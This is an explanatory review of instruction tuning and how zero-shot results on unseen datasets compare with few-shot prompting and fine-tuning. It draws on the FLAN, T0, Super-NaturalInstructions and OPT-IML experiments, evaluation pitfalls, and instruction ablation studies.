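# Instruction tuning, zero-shot performance on unseen datasets, and the comparison with few-shot fine-tuning

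## What instruction tuning is and what counts as an unseen dataset

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out written requests. Researchers take many existing tasks (translation, question answering, sorting film reviews into positive and negative), write each one as an instruction with its desired answer, and train the model on the whole collection. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this at Google with a model of 137 billion parameters and more than 60 datasets, and named the result FLAN. They wanted the model to follow instructions for tasks and datasets absent from its training. A narrower alternative is to train a model on some labelled examples from the one dataset that matters. Comparing the two approaches is difficult, mostly because researchers use "unseen" and "few-shot" in several senses.

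### From continuing text to answering it

Instruction tuning starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This procedure treats a request like any other text. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a prompt asking for a tiramisu recipe, which a base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe. That is a reasonable continuation, since requests often come in lists. Wei and colleagues similarly suspected that an instruction without solved examples doesn't look much like pretraining text.

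Hewitt and colleagues also had another language model compare answers from the base version of Llama-2-7B (a 2023 model) with answers from an instruction-tuned version. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons. Yet it assigned a higher probability to an instruction's real response than to a response to another instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. So the base model could already match responses to instructions. It probably answered badly because it assigned even more probability to text that wasn't a response at all.

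Instruction tuning changes which text the model learns to predict. Write r_k for the instruction of task k, x for an input, y for the desired answer and θ for the model's weights. In the form that Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, give it, training looks for the weights that minimise

```
L(θ) = average over tasks k of
         [ average over examples (x, y) of task k of  −log p_θ(y | r_k, x) ]
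```

The quantity inside is the negative log-likelihood of the answer. If the model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 0.5, the example adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. For an answer of several tokens, the example adds the sum of the tokens' negative log-likelihoods, each conditioned on the instruction, the input and the answer so far. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a Meta project that tuned models on about 1,500 tasks, counted only the answer's tokens in the loss, so the models weren't trained to write instructions. The average over tasks is usually weighted. Wei and colleagues sampled larger datasets more often, but capped each at 30,000 examples.

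As *StatLLaMA* (2026) notes, ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss. The difference lies in the data, which here span many tasks and formats.

### One labelled example in four forms

An entailment task asks whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, the premise "The museum closes at noon on Sundays" and the hypothesis "Visitors can enter the museum on Sunday evening" have the label "no". A researcher can use this pair in four ways.

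| Form | What the model receives | What happens to the label "no" | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | "Does the hypothesis follow from the premise? Answer yes or no", then the pair | The tester holds it back and checks the output against it | No |
| Few-shot prompt | A few other pairs from the dataset with their answers, then this pair without one | The tester holds it back, as above | No |
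| Instruction-tuning record | The same instruction and pair | It is the training target, among records from many other tasks | Yes |
| Few-shot fine-tuning record | The same instruction and pair | It is the training target, among a handful to a few hundred records from this dataset alone | Yes |

The last two records can be identical, in which case only the rest of the training set differs. In practice, both also contain markers showing where the request ends and the reply begins. The wording also varies considerably. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, and up to three of them reversed the task, so that a film review labelled "negative" could become a request to write a negative review. The answer can change too. Iyer and colleagues print one question about cause and effect as it appears in four collections, where the right answer is "1" in one and "The bomb exploded."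 in the other three.

Papers often use "few-shot" for both few-shot prompting and few-shot fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while few-shot fine-tuning updates the weights using the examples. When Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beats "few-shot GPT-3" on several datasets, they mean GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt, so the result doesn't show how FLAN compares with GPT-3 fine-tuned on the same examples. Mueller and colleagues used both methods in one study, with three examples in the prompt for one measurement and up to 40 for fine-tuning in another.

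Their fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), now a common way to train large models with limited computing resources. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts about 131,000 if A and B are 16 wide. LoRA works with any kind of training data, so it can be used for both instruction tuning and few-shot fine-tuning.

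### Degrees of unseen

Iyer and colleagues sorted their test data into three kinds: new examples from datasets used in tuning, new datasets from task categories used in tuning, and datasets from held-out categories. A dataset can also be new in its labels. In the earlier *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) separated tests where some of the labels had training data from tests where none did.

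A single target dataset, RTE, shows how much the definition of "unseen" matters. RTE is a collection of entailment pairs from a series of annual challenges. MNLI is another entailment dataset, with premises from speech, fiction and government reports. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark suite that includes both, gives MNLI three labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral) and RTE two, by merging contradiction and neutral into "not entailment". Suppose we test four models on RTE, each tuned on different data.

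| Entailment data used in tuning | New examples? | New dataset? | New label set? | New task type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE's own training examples | Yes | No | No | No |
| MNLI, relabelled with RTE's two classes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MNLI with its three classes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| None, only other tasks such as translation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third model was not trained on any RTE pairs, so its developers can fairly report its RTE score as zero-shot performance on an unseen dataset. Zero-shot means that the model got an instruction and an input but no labelled example from the target dataset. Wei and colleagues chose a stricter rule for FLAN, which bars training on any dataset of the target's task type. Under that rule, RTE counts as seen for the third model, which was trained on other data of that type.

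These degrees of novelty don't follow a strict order. In one of their setups, Yin and colleagues trained on five of the ten topics in a dataset of Yahoo questions and tested on all ten, so the test included new labels from a known dataset. The boundaries between task types are also a matter of judgment. Iyer and colleagues merged "hate speech detection" and "toxic language detection" into one category by hand. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) draw finer distinctions in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They tuned a model on 36 English hate-speech datasets, leaving out one test dataset at a time, and they mark Jigsaw, where a comment can carry several toxicity labels at once, as a task with no equivalent in the remaining training data. Under the broader grouping, Jigsaw would be a new dataset for a familiar task. Both groupings are valid, but readers can't tell from the word "unseen"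 alone which one the researchers used.

All of these rules concern only the tuning data, so even a careful split of the tuning collection can't rule out that the test examples appeared in the pretraining data.

### The two comparisons

One basic comparison sets a tuned model against the same model before tuning, both zero-shot. The difference in score is what the tuning added.

The other comparison is between the instruction-tuned model, still zero-shot, and a model fine-tuned on n labelled examples from the target dataset. It is useful for deciding whether to pay for labels. The result means little without the value of n, since a zero-shot model that outperforms a model fine-tuned on 8 examples may do worse than one fine-tuned on 200. The n at which the fine-tuned model starts to do better is the break-even point. The result also depends on whether the labels are used to train a base model,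 an instruction-tuned model, or a small classifier built for the task.

Many base models have already been trained on some instruction data, so comparing a tuned model with its untuned base is less clean than it looks. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a stage between pretraining and later tuning whose data often include text formatted as instructions. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the last phase of pretraining twice from the same checkpoint of a small model, adding 7% instruction data to one run. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, was 43.75 without the instruction data and 51.21 with them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 12.81 to 28.89. Both resulting checkpoints would normally pass as base models, but a study starting from the one trained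 with instruction data would probably find a smaller gain from instruction tuning, because part of the gain was already in the baseline. Because of this concern, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining.

A fair comparison also needs to test both models the same way, but studies don't always do this. Wei and colleagues gave their base model the prompts written for GPT-3 because it handled plain instructions poorly. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found base models well ahead on zero-shot GSM8K, by almost 33 points for Llama3-70B. But it counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded, and the base models' attempts branched from different first tokens while the tuned models' attempts were sampled at random.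 Deliberately varying the attempts may well raise the chance that one succeeds, so it's hard to say how much of the 33-point gap comes from the tuning.

Many recent studies start from a model that its developers have already instruction-tuned. Edman and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, though their paper calls it the "base model", and *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct. These studies measure the effect of domain instruction tuning, which is further training in one or a few fields for a model that can already follow instructions. A small gain in such a study isn't evidence that instruction tuning in general does little, and a large gain may come from learning the habits of a field's annotators.

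### How the scores come about

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it misleads when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 comments are harmless and 10 are hateful, a classifier that labels every comment "harmless" has an accuracy of 90%. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. The F1 of a class combines precision (the share of comments given the label that belong to the class) with recall (the share of comments in the class that were given the label). This classifier scores 0.95 on "harmless" and 0 on "hateful", so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. Edman and colleagues use macro-F1 for most of their tasks.

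ROUGE-L scores free text against a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, gaps allowed, and turns its length into a score between 0 and 1. Mueller and colleagues applied it to every task, which is convenient but rough. If the reference is "the bomb exploded" and the model writes "the bomb was deactivated", the two share "the bomb", so the wrong answer can still score 0.57.

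For tasks with fixed labels, the tester must also choose how to read the model's answer, and this choice can affect results more than the metric does. The tester can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" and take the higher, or can let the model write and then look for an answer in the text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on six instruction-tuned models from 2023. On MMLU, Llama2-7b-Chat scored 34.9 by the probability of its first token and 41.0 by its written answer, and the two methods picked different options on 51.4% of the questions. The model often opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", or refused, so its first token was a poor guide to its eventual choice. The mismatch fell to 35.3% for the Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 13.2% for the one with 70 billion. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out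 another weakness of scoring by probability. The model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, so the exact word "yes" can score lower than "no". To reduce this problem, they added a list of the allowed answers to each prompt.

When models are scored on written answers, the results also depend on whether the answers are valid and which program grades them. The smallest model that Edman and colleagues tuned, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 29.4, compared with 70.3 for the 4-billion version. They attributed much of its failure to output that was neither "yes" nor "no". Comparing label probabilities would have forced a valid choice every time. Munjal and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version on a mathematics test by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another.

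The gain from instruction tuning usually looks smaller when models are scored by label probability than when the tester reads what each model wrote. Scoring by label probability doesn't mark down a base model for rambling instead of answering, and it lowers the score of a tuned model that opens with a courtesy.

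## Experiments that withhold whole task types

The strictest rule for treating a dataset as unseen keeps every dataset of the same task type out of the tuning data. Most of the large experiments that follow this rule date from 2021 and 2022, and their models are far behind current ones. Developers now tune on nearly every kind of task they can collect, which leaves few types to withhold. The older experiments are therefore probably still the cleanest measurements of how tuning affects performance on task types it didn't include.

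### FLAN, one cluster at a time

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and entailment. To test entailment, they tuned their base model, LaMDA-PT, on the other clusters and then gave it entailment questions zero-shot. To test translation, they tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT without the translation datasets. FLAN is therefore a family of models, one for each withheld cluster, and no single model produced all the published scores. They also left out clusters that seemed too similar to the one being tested. For example, theyाexcluded paraphrase datasets, which ask whether two sentences mean the same thing, when testing entailment. Tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

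FLAN has two scores on each dataset, both based on up to ten wordings of the instruction. One is the mean over the wordings, and the other is the score of the wording that did best on the development set, a labelled sample set aside for such choices. On the second measure, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was zero-shot, and on 10 when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. But choosing a wording this way uses labelled examples from the target dataset, so neither count is strictly zero-shot. The choice can matter a lot. On CB, an entailment dataset with only 56 validation examples, FLAN averaged 64.1 over the wordings but scored 83.9 with the best one, just ahead of the 82.1 that GPT-3 reached with solved examples.

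GPT-3 also had different pretraining data, so outperforming it is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning. LaMDA-PT is the better baseline. The table gives its scores zero-shot and with solved examples in the prompt, alongside FLAN's average zero-shot score across prompt wordings. Most rows give accuracy, but the translation row gives BLEU and the WebNLG row gives ROUGE-1, which both measure overlap with a reference text.

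| Target | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot prompt | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 33.3 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| WebNLG (turning data records into sentences) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |
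| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 |

On translation from French, tuning raised the zero-shot score from 7.2 to 35.5, but five solved examples in the prompt brought the untuned model to 34.7. LaMDA-PT could therefore already translate from French, but lacked a clear sign that translation was wanted. Solved examples also helped more than tuning did on WebNLG and SNLI, but on the science questions FLAN scored well above the base model's best result with examples.

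Winogrande belongs to a group of tasks on which tuning had little effect. Across seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference written as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat its base model on only three. The losses were mostly small. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues suggest that pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, so an instruction adds almost nothing. This and the translation result fit the same pattern, in which tuning helps most when the base model can do the task but fails to identify it from the prompt.

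### What the later projects withheld

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), from the open research project BigScience, reported similar results with a different design. It tuned a single model, T0, from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and withheld four task types at once: entailment, pronoun reference, sentence completion, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The paper reported the median score over all the prompts for each dataset and used only the training tasks to choose a checkpoint, so no labelled target example influenced the scores. T0's test was stricter than FLAN's in this respect.

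The separation was looser in another respect, because Webson and colleagues kept paraphrase data in the mix. Withholding a task type always requires judging which other tasks overlap with it, and they judged paraphrase to be different from entailment because entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them read through two entailment datasets and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. They concede, though, that some of their question-answering datasets may contain questions that amount to entailment or pronoun reference, and that inspecting them all was impractical.

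T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets. It improved on its own base model by about 6 to 46 points. The median score on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, rose from 48.9 to 94.7, and the median on RTE rose from 51.8 to 81.2. On the word-sense test, where guessing gives 50, the median rose only from 50.2 to 57.2.

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors and withheld 12 types. They also removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. Their model, Tk-Instruct, wrote its own answers instead of choosing among options, and they scored it by ROUGE-L on a scale of 100. The main results aren't zero-shot, because each prompt included a definition of the task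 and two solved examples. Even with these examples, the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 30.2, barely more than a program that copies the answer from one of them (28.5), while Tk-Instruct scored 62.0.

For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues withheld some categories entirely and others in part. To find near-copies, they looked for shared runs of 13 words between tuning tasks and test tasks and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand. They tested the model on several suites, including those used for FLAN and T0, which allows a rough comparison. T0's averages below are the means of its median scores on the 11 datasets.

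| Model | Left out of the tuning data | Test | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137B | One cluster for each copy of the model | 15 test sets, zero-shot | 52.5 | 62.3 |
| T0, 11B | Four task types at once | 11 datasets, zero-shot | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 12 task types | 119 English tasks, two solved examples in each prompt | 30.2 | 62.0 |
| OPT-IML, 175B | Some categories entirely, others in part | FLAN's 15 test sets, zero-shot | 40.6 | 65.7 |

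All four gains are large, and they are too consistent across teams and base models to be due to chance. The instruction-tuned models still scored well below models trained on the target task. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 1,000 labelled examples from each test task, it scored 74.3, about 12 points above Tk-Instruct. The gap was much wider on MNLI, where FLAN averaged 51.1 and a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI's training set scored 92.2.

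FLAN's successor used a weaker form of withholding. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) studies the 1,836 tasks used to tune Google's Flan-T5 models and the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. The researchers held back two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The latter is a set of 23 tasks on which an earlier Google model had scored below human raters. MMLU was an unseen dataset but hardly an unseen task type, because the collection contains a lot of other question-answering data. The researchers tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on rival collections. It scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU with the new collection, compared with 41.4 with FLAN's 2021 data and 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions. The 50.3 was also higher than the 49.1 scored by the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, however, the 2021 data did slightly better than the new collection,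 28.1 to 26.2.

### How much of the gain is a matter of wording

The untuned models' scores in these comparisons depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. The OPT-IML results allow a check on this, because Iyer and colleagues tested the same two models on some of the same datasets with different prompts. One set came from the developers of OPT, the base model, who had adapted it from the GPT-3 prompts. Those prompts had been refined considerably to get the best results from untuned models. The other prompts came from the T0 and FLAN projects, and their scores are averages over many wordings, including poor ones.

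| Dataset | Refined prompts, OPT → OPT-IML (175B) | Instruction prompts, averaged, OPT → OPT-IML (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 82.9 → 83.3 | 57.0 → 95.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 58.4 → 58.2 | 50.8 → 79.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.0 → 70.8 | 39.4 → 80.5 |
| Winogrande | 73.7 → 73.0 | 50.1 → 56.6 |
| RTE | 60.3 → 84.8 | 54.0 → 73.4 |

On StoryCloze, instruction tuning raised the score by 0.4 points when the prompt looked like ordinary text to be continued and by 38 points when it was an instruction. The untuned model already chose story endings well with the first kind of prompt but was close to guessing with the second. The 38-point gain matters to someone who wants to type instructions and get answers, but it greatly overstates how much better the model became at judging stories.

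The comparison is fairer when each model gets the kind of prompt that suits it. On StoryCloze, the untuned model's best score is then 82.9 and the tuned model's is 95.0, a gain of 12 points. The gain is about 21 points on OpenBookQA, 14 on ARC-Easy and 25 on RTE, while Winogrande shows a slight loss. Part of the remaining gain may come from prompts that list the possible answers. These let a tuned model compare the options, whereas a refined prompt typically has the model score each answer separately. This difference would help explain why OpenBookQA gains nothing in one column of the table and 29 points in the other.

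Solved examples in the prompt also shrink the gain from instruction tuning. Over OPT's own 14 tasks, tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot average from 61.4 to 68.2, but with up to 32 solved examples it raised the average only from 69.9 to 70.3. The 30-billion-parameter model kept more of its gain, rising from 60.5 to 64.4 with solved examples. On these tasks, tuning and solved examples seem to give the larger model mostly the same information.

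Tuned models can also do poorly on an unfamiliar task because of its format. Iyer and colleagues withheld several categories entirely, including word analogy, on which one tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored 17.2 zero-shot and 57.8 with five examples. When they added just 0.5% dialogue data to the tuning mix, the zero-shot score dropped to 10.4. They found from the outputs that the model had become worse at following the required answer format. They warn that a low score in a category does not necessarily mean the model lacks the skill the category is named after.

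This problem was more serious for T0. Wang and colleagues tested it on their own withheld tasks, where it scored 32.3, only 2.1 points above the untuned T5. They suspect that the style of the instructions was responsible. T0 had been trained on fairly short prompts without solved examples, while these prompts contained long task definitions followed by two examples. On its original evaluation suite, T0 had gained 19 points on average over a nearly identical base model. The change in prompt style seems to have removed most of that gain, although the tasks were different as well. A model's ability to generalise to new task types can evidently depend on whether the prompts have a familiar form.

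T0 also had trouble with sentence completion, with a median of 33.7 on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25. When Webson and colleagues removed the instruction and presented the passage as plain text to be continued, the median rose to 57.9, about the same as FLAN's score. The same change made no real difference on Winogrande, so redundant instructions can't be the whole explanation.

### More tasks

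If tuning teaches something general about following instructions, training on a wider range of tasks should improve performance on the withheld ones. Wei and colleagues tested this by withholding entailment, common sense and closed-book question answering (questions with no passage to consult), then adding the other seven task clusters to the training data one at a time, largest first. The average on the withheld clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising when the last cluster was added. Using as many as four datasets per cluster instead of one also improved the average by almost 10%.

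With hundreds of tasks, the growth takes a regular form. Wang and colleagues found that the score on withheld types rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training tasks, T:

```
score(T) ≈ a + b · log2(T)
```

Each doubling of the number of training tasks adds about the same number of points to the score. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757. That is 5.9 points over about 2.6 doublings, or roughly 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 2.3 points would take another 757 tasks. Adding more examples of the same tasks did little, and the score stopped improving at about 64 examples per task.

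Longpre and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth on MMLU up to all 1,836 tasks. On tasks that were in the training mix, however, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. This would be expected if a broader mix trades some skill on particular tasks for a more general ability. The OPT-IML results match only partly. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 16 to 1,024, performance improved most on unseen tasks and stayed level on familiar ones. In a second experiment, adding whole categories improved zero-shot results on unseen tasks but tended to lower results with five examples in the prompt. That experiment had less room to show an effect because its first four categories already contained 673 tasks.

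The growth isn't always smooth either. In Webson and colleagues' full table of results, RTE fell from 81.2 to 65.0 and CB from 78.6 to 71.4 when they went from 39 training datasets to 49, although they describe the medians on all five withheld entailment datasets as rising. Both recovered, to 84.8 and 83.9, in a third model with 55 datasets. None of the added datasets was an entailment dataset. Swings of 16 points or more from a change in the rest of the mix are a reason to be careful with any single score on a single withheld dataset.

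How researchers build the tasks can matter as much as how many there are. Longpre and colleagues made extra tasks by input inversion, which swaps question and answer, so that a question-answering dataset also yields requests to write a question. Without the inverted tasks, zero-shot MMLU fell from 50.3 to 41.7, a drop nearly as large as the new collection's lead over the 2021 data. Rebalancing the sources added about 5 points, and including some prompts with solved examples added 3, even though the test prompt had none.

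### Smaller models

FLAN's most surprising result was that the effect of instruction tuning depended on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On the withheld clusters, tuning clearly helped the two largest models but made the three smaller ones worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity and left little for new tasks.

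That can't be a general rule about models of 8 billion parameters, because T0 improved with 11 billion, and Webson and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter version improved too. They point to two differences. T5 had learned in pretraining to fill in missing stretches of text, which they consider much more effective than only predicting the next word. Their prompts were also longer and more varied than FLAN's. They ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

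The small T0, with 3 billion parameters, showed a clear benefit from tuning on only five of the eleven datasets. On those five, which include RTE, CB and StoryCloze, its medians were well above those of the untuned 11-billion-parameter model, the only untuned model in the full results. On the other six, it was within three points of guessing. Those six include all three rounds of ANLI, a set of entailment questions that people wrote to fool language models. The full-sized T0 was above guessing on all eleven datasets.

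Other work on small models has found similar results. In the task-count experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the smallest T5 was the only size whose MMLU score peaked before training included all 1,836 tasks. The larger models kept improving, which is at least compatible with a limit on capacity. *An Exploration of Methods for Zero-shot Transfer in Small Language Models* separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of general multi-task training in models below 500 million parameters. General multi-task training improved performance by 31% on average, and further training on tasks from the target's domain added another 37.6%. Instruction tuning added only about 2%.

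Wang and colleagues found that Tk-Instruct's score rose steadily with model size. A mid-sized T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks, so more tasks can partly make up for a smaller model. But these results don't establish that tuning helped the smallest models, because untuned scores may also rise with size. The 8-billion-parameter threshold probably reflects FLAN's base model and its modest set of tasks. Hewitt and colleagues found that tuning greatly improved Llama-2-7B, which is below that threshold, though they tested it on open-ended requests and not on a withheld task type.

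### What withholding can and cannot isolate

For a withheld task type c, these experiments estimate

```
effect on c = score on c of the base model tuned on everything except c
              − score on c of the same base model, untuned
```

The tuned and untuned models start from the same weights, so if both get the same prompts, the tuning must have caused any difference between them. FLAN's base model got the GPT-3 prompts, so FLAN's published differences combine the effects of the tuning and the prompts. The T0 comparison avoids this problem by using identical prompts, but those prompts suited the untuned model badly.

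Withholding a task type measures the effect of the whole tuning mix, but can't show how much each source contributed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their cluster experiment. They added the clusters in one fixed order, and each cluster's contribution might have been different if they had added it earlier. Withholding one cluster leaves 11, which can be combined in 2,048 ways, too many to test on a large model. The rising curves also can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their average usefulness.

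A task type withheld from the tuning data may still be common in the web text used for pretraining. Webson and colleagues give the example of sites that list trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for closed-book question answering. They think such material plays a large part in zero-shot performance generally. The FLAN and T0 teams both searched their pretraining data for text from the test sets, but this finds only copies of the test examples, not other examples of the same task. These experiments show that tuning on other tasks makes a model better at a task type it wasn't tuned on. They don't show whether the model learned something new about the task or became more likely to use what it had learned in pretraining, though the translation scores suggest that the second effect is often larger.

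### Reserved evaluations in recent work

Withholding a whole task type has become impractical for a general-purpose model because developers want it to be good at everything. Comparisons of released models, such as the one Munjal and colleagues published in 2026, can't replace these experiments, because developers seldom disclose enough about their tuning data to show which task types were missing. Some developers instead reserve a set of tests for the end. The Allen Institute for AI used one suite of tests to choose the data and methods for Tülu 3, an open family of models from 2024, and kept a second, unseen suite for the final evaluation. This guards against tuning choices that only suit the familiar tests, but it is a weaker condition than FLAN's because the reserved tests mostly cover skills that the training data also cover. Tülu 3 also went through preference training and reinforcement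 learning after instruction tuning, so its final scores reflect all three.

IFBench, a 2025 benchmark also from the Allen Institute, holds out kinds of instruction. Its instructions set conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Models had become very good at the small set of conditions in the standard test, IFEval, and developers had begun to train on similar ones. IFBench contains 58 new conditions. Most of the models tested had overfitted to the old conditions and did much worse on the new ones. Even in models far stronger than FLAN or T0, the ability to follow one kind of formatting rule carried over only partly to other kinds.

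## Experiments that alter or remove the instructions

Withholding a task type from training shows how much instruction tuning helps, but not what the model learned from it. The model may have learned to use an instruction to work out what to do. It may only have learned what answers usually look like, such as one word from a short list. Or it may have gained skills from the training tasks that would have carried over without instructions. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the instructions in the training data and measuring how much of the gain remains.

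### Training on the same tasks without instructions

To test whether training on many tasks was enough without instructions, Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT again on two other versions of FLAN's data. In one, the model got only inputs and outputs, so a translation example was an English sentence and its French equivalent. In the other, the name of the task and dataset came before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They tested the input-only version with FLAN's normal instructions, since an input alone doesn't indicate which task to do. They tested the other version both with those instructions and with the task and dataset names.

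| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

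The untuned LaMDA-PT, with GPT-3's prompts, averages about 38 on the same datasets, so tuning on bare inputs and outputs gave no gain overall. On closed-book questions, the input-only version scored 25.5, compared with about 36 for the untuned model. Adding dataset names recovered roughly half the difference between the input-only version and FLAN.

On entailment, however, the version trained and tested with dataset names beat FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to its score of 83.9 on the tiny CB dataset. Without CB, both models average about 54 on entailment. An unfamiliar dataset name worked as well as a full instruction on this cluster, but much less well on the other three.

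The input-only version scored low partly because it was trained without instructions but tested with them. The version in the last row of the table doesn't have this problem, and FLAN still scores 8 points higher. Varying the instructions mattered much less than including them. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one had a very small effect when each cluster contained one dataset, and none when it contained four.

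### Simplified definitions and wrong examples

FLAN's ablation removed the instructions completely. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) kept part of the instructions but removed most of their meaning. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions, altering either the task definitions or the solved examples in the dataset's prompts.

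Their simplified definitions list only the possible labels. For a task that shows a story with two candidate middles and asks which one makes the story implausible, the simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most tasks with free-text answers, the simplified definition is empty. In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but trained on what they call delusive examples, whose answers have the right form but are wrong.

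Models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones, on both classification and free-text tasks. This held from 10 to 800 training examples per task. Training on wrong examples instead of correct ones made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and correct examples gave only a slight advantage at 200. The untuned T5 had a ROUGE-L of about 22, and models tuned on altered instructions reached about 46.

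The full definitions gave slightly better ROUGE-L scores on classification than the simplified ones. To see why, Kung and Peng examined a task about what a number in a text refers to, where 94% of the correct answers contain the word "REFERENCE". The full definition uses that word eight times. The model trained on it predicted "REFERENCE" in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained on the simplified version, and so got partial credit. Neither model gave any exactly correct answers for that class. At least on this task, the advantage seems to come from the repeated word rather than a better understanding of the definition.

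They also tried other models. Alpaca is a 2023 version of LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, and they tested it without further tuning.

| Model | Test | Full definitions or prompts | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3B, retrained | T0's test tasks, overall score | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned on the tasks | Classification, exact match | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned on the tasks | Free text, ROUGE-L | 48.8 | 45.8 |
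| Alpaca-7B, as released | Classification, exact match | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, as released | Free text, ROUGE-L | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Alpaca scored almost 10 points lower on free text without the full definitions, so it was using them. The small T5 models were also affected by their prompts. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples into the test prompts, every model did worse, including the one trained on wrong examples. The largest drops were on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where a worked example shows which relation the answer should follow.

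### What a random guess scores

For classification, Kung and Peng added a baseline that picks one of the allowed labels at random. It got 42.6% of the answers right. The untuned T5 got 12.8%, and after tuning on a single example from each training task it got 43%. Over the same step, the share of its answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%. A model's score is the product of two quantities:

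```
exact match = (share of answers that are valid labels)
              × (share of valid answers that are right)

untuned T5:              0.27 × 0.47 ≈ 0.13
one example per task:    0.97 × 0.44 ≈ 0.43
```

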